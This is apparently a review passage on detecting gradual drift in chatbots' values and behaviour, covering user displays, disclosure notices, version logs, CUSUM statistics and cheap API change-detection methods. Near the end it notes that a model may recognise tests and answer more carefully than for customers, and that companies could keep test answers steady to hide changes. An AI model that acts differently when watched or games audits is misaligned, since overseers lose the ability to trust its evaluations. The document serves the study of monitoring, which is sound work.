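The largest gap in the evidence is the changes that nobody noticed. Researchers learn about cases from user posts, press coverage and sometimes an explanation from the company, all of which follow when users notice a change. Any collection of complaints therefore leaves out unnoticed changes, which are most likely to be slow ones, and makes users look more observant than they are.

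Researchers could reduce this bias by starting with changes whose dates are already known from tests, then searching for complaints about them. The Reddit posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected run to December 2025, so they cover the week when GPT-5 began to refuse passages about medication abortion. If posts about these refusals increased that week, some users had noticed. No increase could mean that users missed the change, didn't mind it, or never asked about the subject.

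## Displays and notices that tell users a chatbot has changed

People who miss a change in a chatbot might notice it if the provider pointed it out on screen. The provider could display measurements of the model, show old answers beside new ones, or issue a notice whenever it alters something. Researchers have tested some of these ideas on users, but mostly in single sessions, and none of their experiments included a change that took months.

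### A gauge of the model's internal activity

Karny and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab, built a chat window with a display beside it showing how strongly the model leaned towards or away from six traits: empathy, toxicity, romance, sycophancy, sophistication and a robotic manner. The readings came from activity inside the model, not from its text. Companies such as OpenAI don't give outsiders access to that activity, so the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that anyone can download and run.

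As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find the pattern that goes with empathy, the researchers instructed the model to be compassionate in some runs and detached in others, and had it answer the same 40 questions each way. They averaged the activations for the compassionate answers and subtracted the average for the detached ones. The result is a vector, v, which points from detachment towards empathy. During a conversation, they took the activations at the end of the user's latest message, a, and calculated a score just before the model began to reply:

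s = a·v/‖v‖²

The dot product a·v multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The score measures how far the model's current state extends in the direction of the trait, in multiples of v's length. If v were (3, 4) and a were (6, 2), the score s would be 26/25, or 1.04. A negative score means the model leans towards the opposite trait. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to +1.

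The experiment had 246 participants, who each held two ten-minute conversations, one with a helpful assistant and one with an opinionated character that would play any role. They read the chatbot's system prompt, predicted its six traits, chatted with it, and then rated how it had behaved. Nobody had a display in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions:

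- 81 people saw only a list of the traits with definitions.
- 85 saw a wheel of trait scores calculated once from the system prompt.
- 80 saw a wheel that updated after every message, a chart of how a trait had moved during the conversation, and a cue naming the trait that had just changed most.

The error measure was the root mean squared difference between a person's ratings and the model's scores, both on the scale from −1 to +1:

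error = √[sum over the six traits of (rating − score)² / 6]

Someone who was off by 0.5 on every trait would have an error of 0.5.

Without a display, talking to the chatbot did not improve people's judgment of it. In the first conversation, the average error rose from 0.57 before chatting to 0.63 afterwards for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Karny and colleagues measured these errors against the score calculated from the system prompt. When they used the average score over the conversation instead, the errors after chatting were similar, at 0.64 and 0.69.

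Both displays helped in the second conversation. The average error was 0.36 standard deviations lower with a display than without one (d = −0.36), and 0.32 lower with the updating display than with the fixed one (d = −0.32, p = 0.037). A difference of 0.36 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with a display would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. Statistics from the first conversation imply that people's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a display probably reduced the error by only about 0.06. The paper also reports an average error of 0.33 with a display, but that improvement is too large for d = −0.36.

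By the end, people without a display rated their ability to predict the model's behaviour 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their trust in it had risen by 0.27 points. People with a display showed no such increase, so a display may also prevent overconfidence.

### What the gauge can miss

The experiment treated the model's internal score as the correct answer, so participants could be marked wrong even if they described the chatbot's text accurately. One participant asked for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator, then called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest empathy rating. But the model's empathy score was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38. Karny and colleagues concede that the replies read as supportive on the surface. The kind wording may have hidden a real lack of empathy, or the score may have been misleading.

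The researchers tested the scores by writing system prompts that called for each trait at ten different strengths. The scores tracked the intended strength closely (R² of at least 0.90), and three people who rated a sample of the prompts were within about one point of the intended level on average. This shows that the scores respond to instructions, but not that they match what a reader would see in a reply. Comparing the scores with outside readers' ratings of the participants' conversations would test that more directly.

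People with the updating display saw the numbers that the researchers used to grade them. Karny and colleagues argue that participants still had to combine many readings into one judgment, so they weren't simply reading off the answer. But averaging those readings is different from learning to recognise sycophancy in text. A third conversation without the display could have shown whether people had learned anything lasting.

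The updating display would also be poorly suited to slow change. Its cue compares each turn only with the one before. In simulations, a single message written to provoke a trait moved scores by about 0.23 on average. If the café owner's assistant became more sycophantic by 0.02 per message, some other trait would almost always have changed more. The chart covers a whole conversation, but it would not show changes over the months between January and July.

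A provider could extend the chart across months, but each vector is specific to one model. After replacing the weights, the provider would have to calculate new vectors and rescale the scores, so the gauge could show the same score before and after a real change in the answers. The provider would also control the gauge, and Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could understate sycophancy to make its product look safer.

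An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that a display could also make users worse at monitoring a chatbot, by reassuring them without prompting them to check anything. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Those who saw a fixed wheel of predicted traits trusted the chatbot more than those who did not, but revised their instructions no more often.

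### Warnings about individual answers

A second model can also check the chatbot's answers. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a browser extension that sends each ChatGPT or Claude answer to another model, by default one from a different company. That model looks for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery and overconfidence, and the extension marks any it finds. The 45 participants, who used chatbots for at least an hour a day, had the extension for two weeks. It hid the warnings in the first week and showed them in the second.

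Nearly all participants said the warnings had made them more aware of possible harms from AI, but this did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in their behaviour. One participant reported writing with less emotion after learning how many answers were flattering. The warnings were also far from certain to be right. In 100 test conversations, the checking model's verdict on whether there was any problem matched the researchers' verdict 75% of the time, slightly more often than an independent person's did (71%).

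The extension judges each answer separately, so it does not show users whether flattery has increased since January. The warnings could still provide a fixed baseline if someone counted them and kept the checking model unchanged. The checking model flagged 43.2% of answers in the first week and 43.9% in the second, so the overall rate was steady.

An individual user would find such counts harder to interpret. Each participant received about 78 answers in the second week. With that many, chance alone would typically make one person's share of flagged answers differ by about 8 percentage points between two weeks. One user could therefore miss a rise from 43% to 50%, but it would stand out in the combined data of all 45 participants. Users could detect changes better by sharing their counts, although their conversations are private and they may not want to share them.

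### Old answers beside new ones

With a side-by-side display, users don't have to remember the earlier behaviour, but the choice of examples matters. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 people and a computer agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and software then offered an updated version. One group received only a text notice and had no choice about the update. The others watched the old and new versions play on the same board, then chose between them.

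Some updates made the agent worse across a standard set of 18 boards. Participants correctly rejected these updates 72.7% of the time after watching the two versions on the board where the versions' scores differed most, but only 42.0% of the time after watching them on the board they had just used for corrections. The agent could improve on that board while getting worse on others. Participants knew updates could be harmful, so a general warning was not enough to prevent the mistake.

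Resending January's question could show the café owner how advice about a second shop has changed, but not whether the assistant has become more lenient about debt or hiring. A provider could instead show her the questions on which the old and new versions differ most. In the game, software could find the most revealing board because every outcome had a score. There is no agreed score for values, so the provider would have to decide which differences matter. The most extreme examples could also make the typical change look larger than it is.

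Users' preferences would not reliably identify the best display. Solomon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall satisfaction among the three side-by-side displays, although one exposed harmful updates much better than the others.

Chatbot answers are harder to compare than moves in a game because wording varies by chance. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), Hedderich, Wang and colleagues gave 50 people two groups of ten short texts written by a language model and asked how the groups differed. In one pair of groups, the doctor's gender differed, and fewer than 60% of participants found this unaided. In the other pair, farm stories set in Kansas mentioned corn, while those set in Kenya mentioned beans and maize, and only 25% found the difference.

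In the farm stories, 54% of participants reported differences other than the crops, although only the crops differed systematically. More people reported a false difference than found the real one, even with all the texts in front of them. Participants did better when the researchers' software pointed out words that were more common in one group of texts, especially with the farm stories. A display that highlights consistent differences would probably help users more than one that only shows two answers side by side.

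Comparing answers also takes time. In pilot tests for *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), people needed at least five minutes to name a few differences between two models' responses. Professionals may be willing to spend that time. *LLM Comparator* (2024) describes a side-by-side tool that its makers tested with six engineers, researchers and data scientists at their own company. Someone who opens a chatbot for business advice is unlikely to spend five minutes comparing it with its previous version first.

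Software could compare two versions of a chatbot and give users a short description of what changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used a language model to describe undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It found, for example, that the newer version used more tables. In a separate count, the share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Users could easily understand a notice about tables. It would be more useful to tell them that the chatbot now sides with them more often, but that change is harder to count.

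### Yes-or-no markers and regular summaries

A display could also record separate events, such as "refused this request in January, answers it now". In the lake-freeze experiments, a yes-or-no record made a warming trend seem larger than a temperature chart did, which suggests that this format could make gradual change easier to see. Nobody seems to have tested it on chatbot users.

Someone would have to decide when to show a marker. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes counting a behavioural shift whenever a chosen measure changes by more than a set threshold. In one example, three successive versions of a model correctly recommend urgent medical help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. The fall to 20% would exceed almost any threshold. But the paper measures each shift against the version just before it, so the baseline moves with every update.

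Suppose a display marks an update only if the rate has changed by more than 10 percentage points since the previous version. If each of ten updates lowers the rate by 5 points, it would fall from 90% to 40% without a marker. If the display compared every version with the original 90%, a marker would appear at the third update. Without a fixed baseline, a yes-or-no display can therefore miss slow change as easily as a person can.

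Markers such as "used to refuse" and "now refuses" also need to be based on repeated answers to each request. If an unchanged chatbot refuses each of 100 requests 90% of the time, making each request once in January and once in July would produce about nine "used to refuse" markers and nine "now refuses" markers. Users might find these markers convincing because each one describes answers the chatbot really gave. Making each request many times and showing how often the chatbot refused would prevent most of these misleading markers.

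Regular summaries would suit behaviour that varies from one conversation to the next. *MemUse* (2026) describes a diary chatbot that lets users read a one-sentence summary of each day and a 100-word summary of each month before they start a session. These summaries cover what users talked about, not how the chatbot behaved, and are not meant to reveal drift. A provider could adapt the idea by telling the café owner, who kept no record of her own, that her assistant advised against 7 of 12 plans in January but only 2 of 12 in July.

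If a summary shows a user that the chatbot now approves of her plans more often, she would still have to judge whether her plans had improved. A chatbot that has become more sycophantic might describe its own approval as well deserved, so it would be safer for a separate model that stays the same to write the summary.

### Telling users what a chatbot's instructions are

A display has to detect a change, but a company already knows about the changes it makes on purpose and could announce them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how much the content of such a notice matters. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It had instructions to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that goal. Participants rated their support for the policy before and after the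 conversation.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made almost no difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In the group with no notice, 98% correctly said so. The fuller notice roughly halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. It stated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would defend and quoted its instructions. People who saw it were also more likely to disagree openly. About 15.5% used a phrase such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those with no notice.

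These results are more encouraging than those of the book experiment, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not clearly reduce sponsored choices. This may be because participants in the British experiment read the actual instructions, including the one to hide the goal. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all the information together, so they cannot say which part worked. They also caution that the effect might fade if people saw the same notice repeatedly.

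Afterwards, 97.8% of people who had seen only the AI label recalled it, and 79.1% of those who had seen the fuller notice recalled the disclosure of the chatbot's intent. However, 29.5% of people who had seen no notice also remembered an AI label, while only 1.4% of those who had seen just the AI label falsely recalled a disclosure of intent. Measured by d′, which accounts for false recall, memory was therefore better for the disclosure (3.0) than for the AI label (2.5), although fewer people recalled the disclosure. A company that only asked recipients whether they remembered a notice could badly overestimate how many had read it.

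The chatbot in the experiment had the same instructions throughout, so the experiment did not test a change. It still suggests that a notice reading "we have updated your assistant" would help users little, because it leaves out what the assistant will now do differently. When xAI told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, a notice quoting the new instruction would have been more useful.

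Even a full notice covers only the changes the company intended, so an honest announcement of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would not have mentioned flattery. Companies may also hesitate to be specific. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign behind it less acceptable and supported stronger penalties.

### Fixed versions and change logs

To compare a chatbot with its past behaviour, an outsider needs to know which version is running. Abraham and Bucknall examined this in their Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates nine companies that sell access to their models. One researcher answered up to 29 questions about each company from public documents and ordinary use of its service, and the other audited the evidence. Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 points (44%) and ranged from 8 (Meta) to 23 (OpenAI).

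| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model names | 9 of 9 |
| A public change log or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation for staying on a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the version behind each general name | 2 of 9 |
| Clear notes on safety-related changes | 2 of 9 |
| The exact version behind its consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way for outsiders to match an evaluation to the model in use | 0 of 9 |

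The nine companies' change logs covered launches and prices better than behaviour. Only three or four of the companies described how a version's behaviour had changed (the paper gives both numbers). A user who reads a log may learn that a new model exists but not that the old one now refuses different requests.

Software developers can often avoid unexpected updates by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated model instead of a general name. A provider can point a general name at a new version, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that this was true of the ChatGPT-5 name in Kirgis and colleagues' tests. Pinning also lets developers compare the old and new models on the same questions before switching.

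Pinning a version may not stop filters and other parts of the service from changing, and it lasts only until the company retires that version. For example, Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku on its own service on 20 April 2026, although Amazon's service listed it until 10 September. Pinning also offers little to the café owner, who uses a consumer app. None of the seven companies with both an app and a developer service disclosed which dated version the app was running. A file of saved answers gives her a more dependable baseline than a version name.

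Fixed names would not be enough to connect a safety evaluation with the model that people use. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers request versions with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not identify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic comes closer. According to its report on Claude Opus 4.7, evaluations used the final released version, but some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions.

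Even if a report named the exact version, an outsider would have to trust the company's label. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters in use matched those evaluated. The problem is not purely technical, since Replicate, a service that hosts models, already identifies each one by a hash, a code calculated from its contents. Someone who records the hash can check later whether the service is still running an identical copy.

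Outsiders could test the behaviour themselves, but six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit or may discourage such tests. Cohere scored nearly as many points as OpenAI for disclosure, yet it bans using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have broader rules against using their services to develop competing products, which could also cover some tests. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access under such a rule in July 2025, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

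### When a company has to announce a change

European law does not clearly require companies to tell users when a chatbot's values change. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but this kind of notice made almost no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most powerful models have further duties. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the European rules often use terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a company must disclose a change or re-evaluate the model. Official guidelines include a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training. A company can alter a chatbot's values by editing a few lines of its system prompt, which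 uses almost no computing power.

Consumer law may reach further. Article 19 of the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services requires companies to inform consumers clearly when they modify an ongoing service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract. They must give reasonable advance notice if the change would harm a consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way. A sudden ban on roleplay in a companion app might count as such harm. It would be harder to argue that making an assistant slightly more agreeable does, especially if each update changes it only a little.

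Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a model for chatbots. Those rules require advertisers to label political advertisements, name the sponsor, and explain any targeting that used personal data. They do not apply to chatbots, but similar rules could require companies to disclose what they have instructed a chatbot to promote.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace the vague terms:

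- A company would have to evaluate a model again if its abilities changed beyond a set amount, it refused significantly more or fewer requests in a fixed safety test, or it gained a dangerous ability.
- It would have to update its documentation if answers to a large set of prompts drifted beyond a set threshold.
- It would have to log any change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or similar parts within a fixed period.

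The logging rule would cover edits like those to Grok, even if nobody had measured their effects. The drift rule would suit gradual change better, but only if companies compared each version with a fixed baseline rather than the previous one. Neither rule would necessarily cover an assistant that becomes more agreeable as its memory of one user grows. The company may have changed nothing, and its test prompts would not include that user's history.

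Companies could also learn to keep a chatbot's answers to the test prompts steady while its other answers changed. Abraham and Bucknall recommend rotating the prompts or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, which they acknowledge would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

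## Automated tracking of a chatbot's answers

An outsider can monitor a chatbot without relying on anyone's memory by asking it the same questions on a schedule. The auditor sends a fixed list of questions in new chats with the chatbot's memory turned off, scores each answer by a written rule, and compares the scores with a fixed baseline. To check the café owner's assistant, the auditor could submit 100 business plans, half sound and half risky, and record the share that the assistant approves. The owner couldn't tell whether approvals rose because her plans had improved, but the auditor can rule that out because the plans on the list stay the same.

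Suppose the assistant again approves 80% of the sound plans and 20% of the risky ones, or 50% overall. If the answers vary independently, the daily approval rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Suppose the rate then rises by 0.08 points a day, from 50% to 64% in 25 weeks. An auditor who compares each week's average with the previous week's would see an average rise of about 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. With an alarm set at three standard errors, this audit has about a 7% chance of raising an alarm during the 25 weeks, compared with 3% if nothing had changed. Automation hardly helps here because the baseline moves with the assistant, as the owner's does. An auditor who compares every week with the first would typically get an alarm after about twelve weeks.

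### Adding up small deviations

Comparing one week with the first still ignores everything in between. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the day's score minus the baseline average, measured in standard deviations of the daily scores. Each day, the test adds z_t to a running total, S_t, and subtracts a small allowance, k, so that chance variation doesn't build up. It resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, h. With k = 0.25 and a starting total of 0, z_t values of 0.9, −0.3 and 1.2 bring the total to 0.65, 0.10 and 1.05. A value of −1.5 the next day would return it to zero.

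Bourazas (2026) explains in the university lectures *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the shift the auditor most wants to catch. A k of 0.25 therefore suits a shift of half a standard deviation. In the example, that shift is 2 points, which is the change if the assistant starts to approve 24% of the risky plans instead of 20%.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Siegmund's approximation, which Chen, Yang and Yao (2018) use in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, estimates the average wait for an alarm:

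average wait ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Δ is the true shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166, or 9.166 when h = 8. If nothing has changed, Δ is −0.25 and the average wait for a false alarm is 738 days. After a shift of half a standard deviation, Δ is +0.25 and the average wait for an alarm is 29 days. The table compares this rule with a simpler one that raises an alarm when a single day's reading is more than three standard deviations above the baseline.

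| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average wait with CUSUM | Average wait with the single-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 738 days | 741 days |
| 0.25 | 84 days | 336 days |
| 0.5 | 29 days | 161 days |
| 1 | 11 days | 44 days |
| 2 | 5 days | 6 days |

Both rules raise false alarms at about the same low rate, but CUSUM catches small lasting shifts several times sooner. It also detects drift. If approvals rise by 0.08 points a day, the total passes 8 after about 40 days, when approvals have risen by only 3 points. But detecting drift requires a fixed baseline. If the auditor compared each day with the previous week's average, the drift would add only about 0.08 standard deviations a day, less than the allowance, and the total would keep falling back to zero.

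Real audits will perform worse than the table suggests. An auditor who estimates the baseline from 30 daily readings is typically off by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that much, false alarms come every 133 days instead of every 738. Readings on successive days may also resemble each other, for example because of a news story. In an example from Bourazas, a test designed to raise a false alarm every 200 readings raises one every 38 when neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5.

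Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. An auditor who tracks ten independent measures for both rises and falls is running twenty tests and will get a false alarm about every 37 days. Raising h to about 13.9 would restore the two-year interval between false alarms, but catching the half-deviation shift would then take about 52 days instead of 29.

There is little evidence yet of how well CUSUM detects drift in chatbots' values. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied it to fairness scores, but with simulated drift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a harder test, using long dialogues with scheduled drift. The researchers developed their detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected drift in 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with the first model and 1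 of 18 with the second. A simpler threshold rule on a different measure detected 11 and 16 of the 18, respectively, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. An auditor should therefore set the baseline and threshold separately for each chatbot.

### Three cheap ways to detect a change

Asking 100 questions a day and scoring the answers costs money, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect that a company has altered a model. Their methods use the services that companies sell to software developers.

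#### Log-probability tracking

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some developer services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x", ask for one token back and record these log-probabilities. The values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the server handles other requests at the same time. The researchers therefore repeat the request, average each token's log-probability in an earlier and a later batch, and calculate the average gap between the batches. They then use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the gap.

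The method was tested on 58 altered versions of each of five small models. On average, an altered model produced a larger gap than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on one example conversation. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly giving the model a set of algebra questions.

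The method was less reliable with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changed one model's weights about 3,000 times less in a single step. The method's sensitivity seems to depend on how much the weights change, which doesn't necessarily match how much the change matters to users.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. In the live test, they compared each batch of 24 readings with the previous one and flagged a change only if the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This is a sensible way to find sudden changes, but because the baseline moves, a company could alter a model slightly every day without triggering an alarm. The researchers suggest CUSUM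 (cumulative sum) as an alternative. Another limitation is that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported log-probabilities.

#### Border inputs

B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's answers. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens almost tie as the most likely first token. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses between tokens. If two tokens' internal scores differ by a small gap, the probability of choosing the higher one is

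P = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/temperature))

With a gap of 0.001, P is 50.03% at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% at a temperature of 0.0001. At the lower temperature, a tiny change in the model can therefore shift its answers from an even split to almost always the same one.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline. Each later check samples each of the five three times and measures how far the mix of answers has moved from the baseline. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model with an exact two-way tie gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, all five would do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

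In tests on nine small models, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best method that used only answers reached 61% at the same cost. The researchers found border inputs, prompts on which a model's top answers are nearly tied, for 78% of 131 live services. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes, one of which a provider's change log confirmed. The baseline is fixed, but it may stop being useful after a change, because once a tie breaks, the prompt reveals little about further changes and the auditor has to find new prompts.

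#### Behavioural fingerprints

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compare short answers to a fixed set of ordinary prompts. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers, as in Cen and colleagues' election study, so that similar answers lie close together. For each prompt, the researchers then calculate the energy distance:

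energy distance = 2 × (average distance between old and new answers) − (average distance among old answers) − (average distance among new answers)

If nothing has changed, the old answers are as far from the new ones as answers within each set are from one another, and the result is close to zero. The researchers add up the distances for all prompts, use a permutation test to account for chance, and combine the evidence from successive fingerprints.

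The researchers tested five kinds of change on models they ran themselves. The next fingerprint revealed four of them, including a switch to a compressed version of the same model. The fifth, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. The method keeps a fixed baseline until it detects a change, then uses the latest fingerprint as the new baseline. An auditor who wants to know how far a chatbot has moved since January should therefore also keep the first fingerprint.

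| Method | What the service must provide | Requests per check | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 1 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First token of each answer | 15 | $2.20 |
| Fingerprints | Short answers | 800 | About $840 |

The last figure is a rough estimate based on the same prices and an assumed 20 input tokens and 5 output tokens per request. Leshin and colleagues check every few hours, which would cost less.

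None of these methods can show whether a model's values have changed. For example, when Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The methods can also miss changes that matter to the café owner, because the chatbot's company may edit the system prompt of its consumer app without changing the developer service.

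### Finding out whether values changed

When a quick test suggests that the chatbot has changed, the auditor can follow up with questions about values. Asking some of these questions every week as well would be safer, because the quick test may miss small changes.

Refusals are the simplest to score, as long as the auditor makes each request several times. For sycophancy, *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether chatbots with memory always take the user's side in moral or social dilemmas, and scores them from 0 (full sycophancy) to 1 (complete resistance). A chatbot that disagreed with everyone might score well on such a scale, so an audit also needs disputes in which the user is right.

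Paired questions work well for tracking political bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares how a chatbot treats a left-leaning topic and a matching right-leaning one. A scoring model gives 0 for equal treatment, 1 for a difference that takes careful reading to detect, and 2 for an obvious one, and it records which side benefits. If the chatbot becomes wordier, both answers change, so the score may not. The auditor has to track which side benefits as well as the score, because a chatbot that moved from a slight left-wing bias to a slight right-wing one would score 1 both times. To track more general political judgments, the auditor can repeatedly ask the chatbot for the same list of verdicts, like the one in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*.

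An overall average can hide opposite changes. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, compared five OpenAI models at recognising toxic comments. Between two of them, accuracy fell by an average of 16.8% on discussions among programmers but rose by 11.8% on general online comments. More than half of the updates they studied improved results with some wordings of the instructions and worsened them with others. They recommend testing each group of questions separately. In the café audit, the rise from 20% to 24% in approvals of risky plans moves the overall figure by 0.5 standard deviations but the figure for risky plans by 0.7, so tracking risky plans separately would let CUSUM detect the rise in about 18 days instead of 29.

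Question sets can reveal only the changes that their writers thought of, but model comparison tools search more widely. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a general claim, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". The researchers then checked the claims on 500 new prompts. A second method passes both models' answers through a third model and looks for internal features that one set of answers activates more often.

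Both methods recognised a model trained to give risky financial advice. The claim about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts but identified the right model every time. Both methods missed another model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman, because few of the prompts could reveal it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models' internal features directly, which might reveal such assumptions, but outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude. The paper describes the method as a first step whose findings need checking by other means.

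These tools need answers from the old model, which may no longer be available. An auditor should therefore save answers to a wide range of ordinary prompts before anyone suspects a change.

### Counting complaints from many users

Companies can also apply the same statistics to user reports. Suppose 1.0% of users normally complain each month, and a change raises this to 1.1%. With n users, the standard error of the complaint rate is √(0.01 × 0.99 / n). The rise of 0.1 percentage points equals three standard errors when n is about 89,000.

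The figure of 89,000 users is right only if the company knows the normal complaint rate exactly. If it compares two months instead, it needs about 187,000 users in each. Even when the normal rate is known, the observed rise with 89,000 users would fall short of three standard errors about half the time. The company would need about 149,000 users for an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold. These figures also depend on complaints being independent. If complaints came in groups of five because users copied one another's posts, the company would need five times as many users.

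A company with 10,000 users a day could apply CUSUM to the daily complaint rate. The same rise would equal about one standard deviation of that rate, so CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 11 days. Random variation is hardly a problem for the largest companies. With 8.9 million users, even a rise from 1.00% to 1.01% would equal three standard errors, but an outage or a price increase could easily cause a rise of that size. The company would then have to find the cause, and could use the question sets to do so.

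Complaints fall when a change pleases users, and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o seems to have pleased those who tried it before release. A company that watches only for rises would miss such a change, so it should also test for falls and investigate unexplained ones just as seriously. A political change could please half of the users and annoy the other half, leaving the total number of complaints the same. The company would be more likely to notice this if it counted complaints by subject or asked users what had changed.

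### Recognisable tests and unreliable scores

A company that wanted to hide a change could look for test questions and treat them differently. A test that sends the letter "x" every hour would be easy to spot, because few customers do that. To avoid detection, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send ordinary questions, once each. They compare each answer with many answers from their own copy of the model and rank it among them by how predictable its words are. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test requires a copy of the original model, so it can't be used on chatbots whose weights are secret.

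The model may also detect a test and answer more carefully than it would for a customer. Questions that read like real messages make this less likely. Rotating the questions, as Abraham and Bucknall recommend, also helps, but new questions have no earlier answers to compare against. The auditor could ask both the old and new sets for a month before dropping the old one.

Audits often use a second language model as a judge, and a company may update that model too. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores can then change even though the answers have stayed the same. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount may not correct the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a new judge can rank the same answers in a different order, and it recommends testing every new judge on a fixed set of examples before using its scores.

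*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns such a set into a continuous check. People score some answers once, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. A change in the chatbot cannot affect these old answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge has changed. In 60 runs with a real switch between two Gemini models as judge, the method always detected the switch and never attributed it to the chatbot. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also set off the main alarm, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

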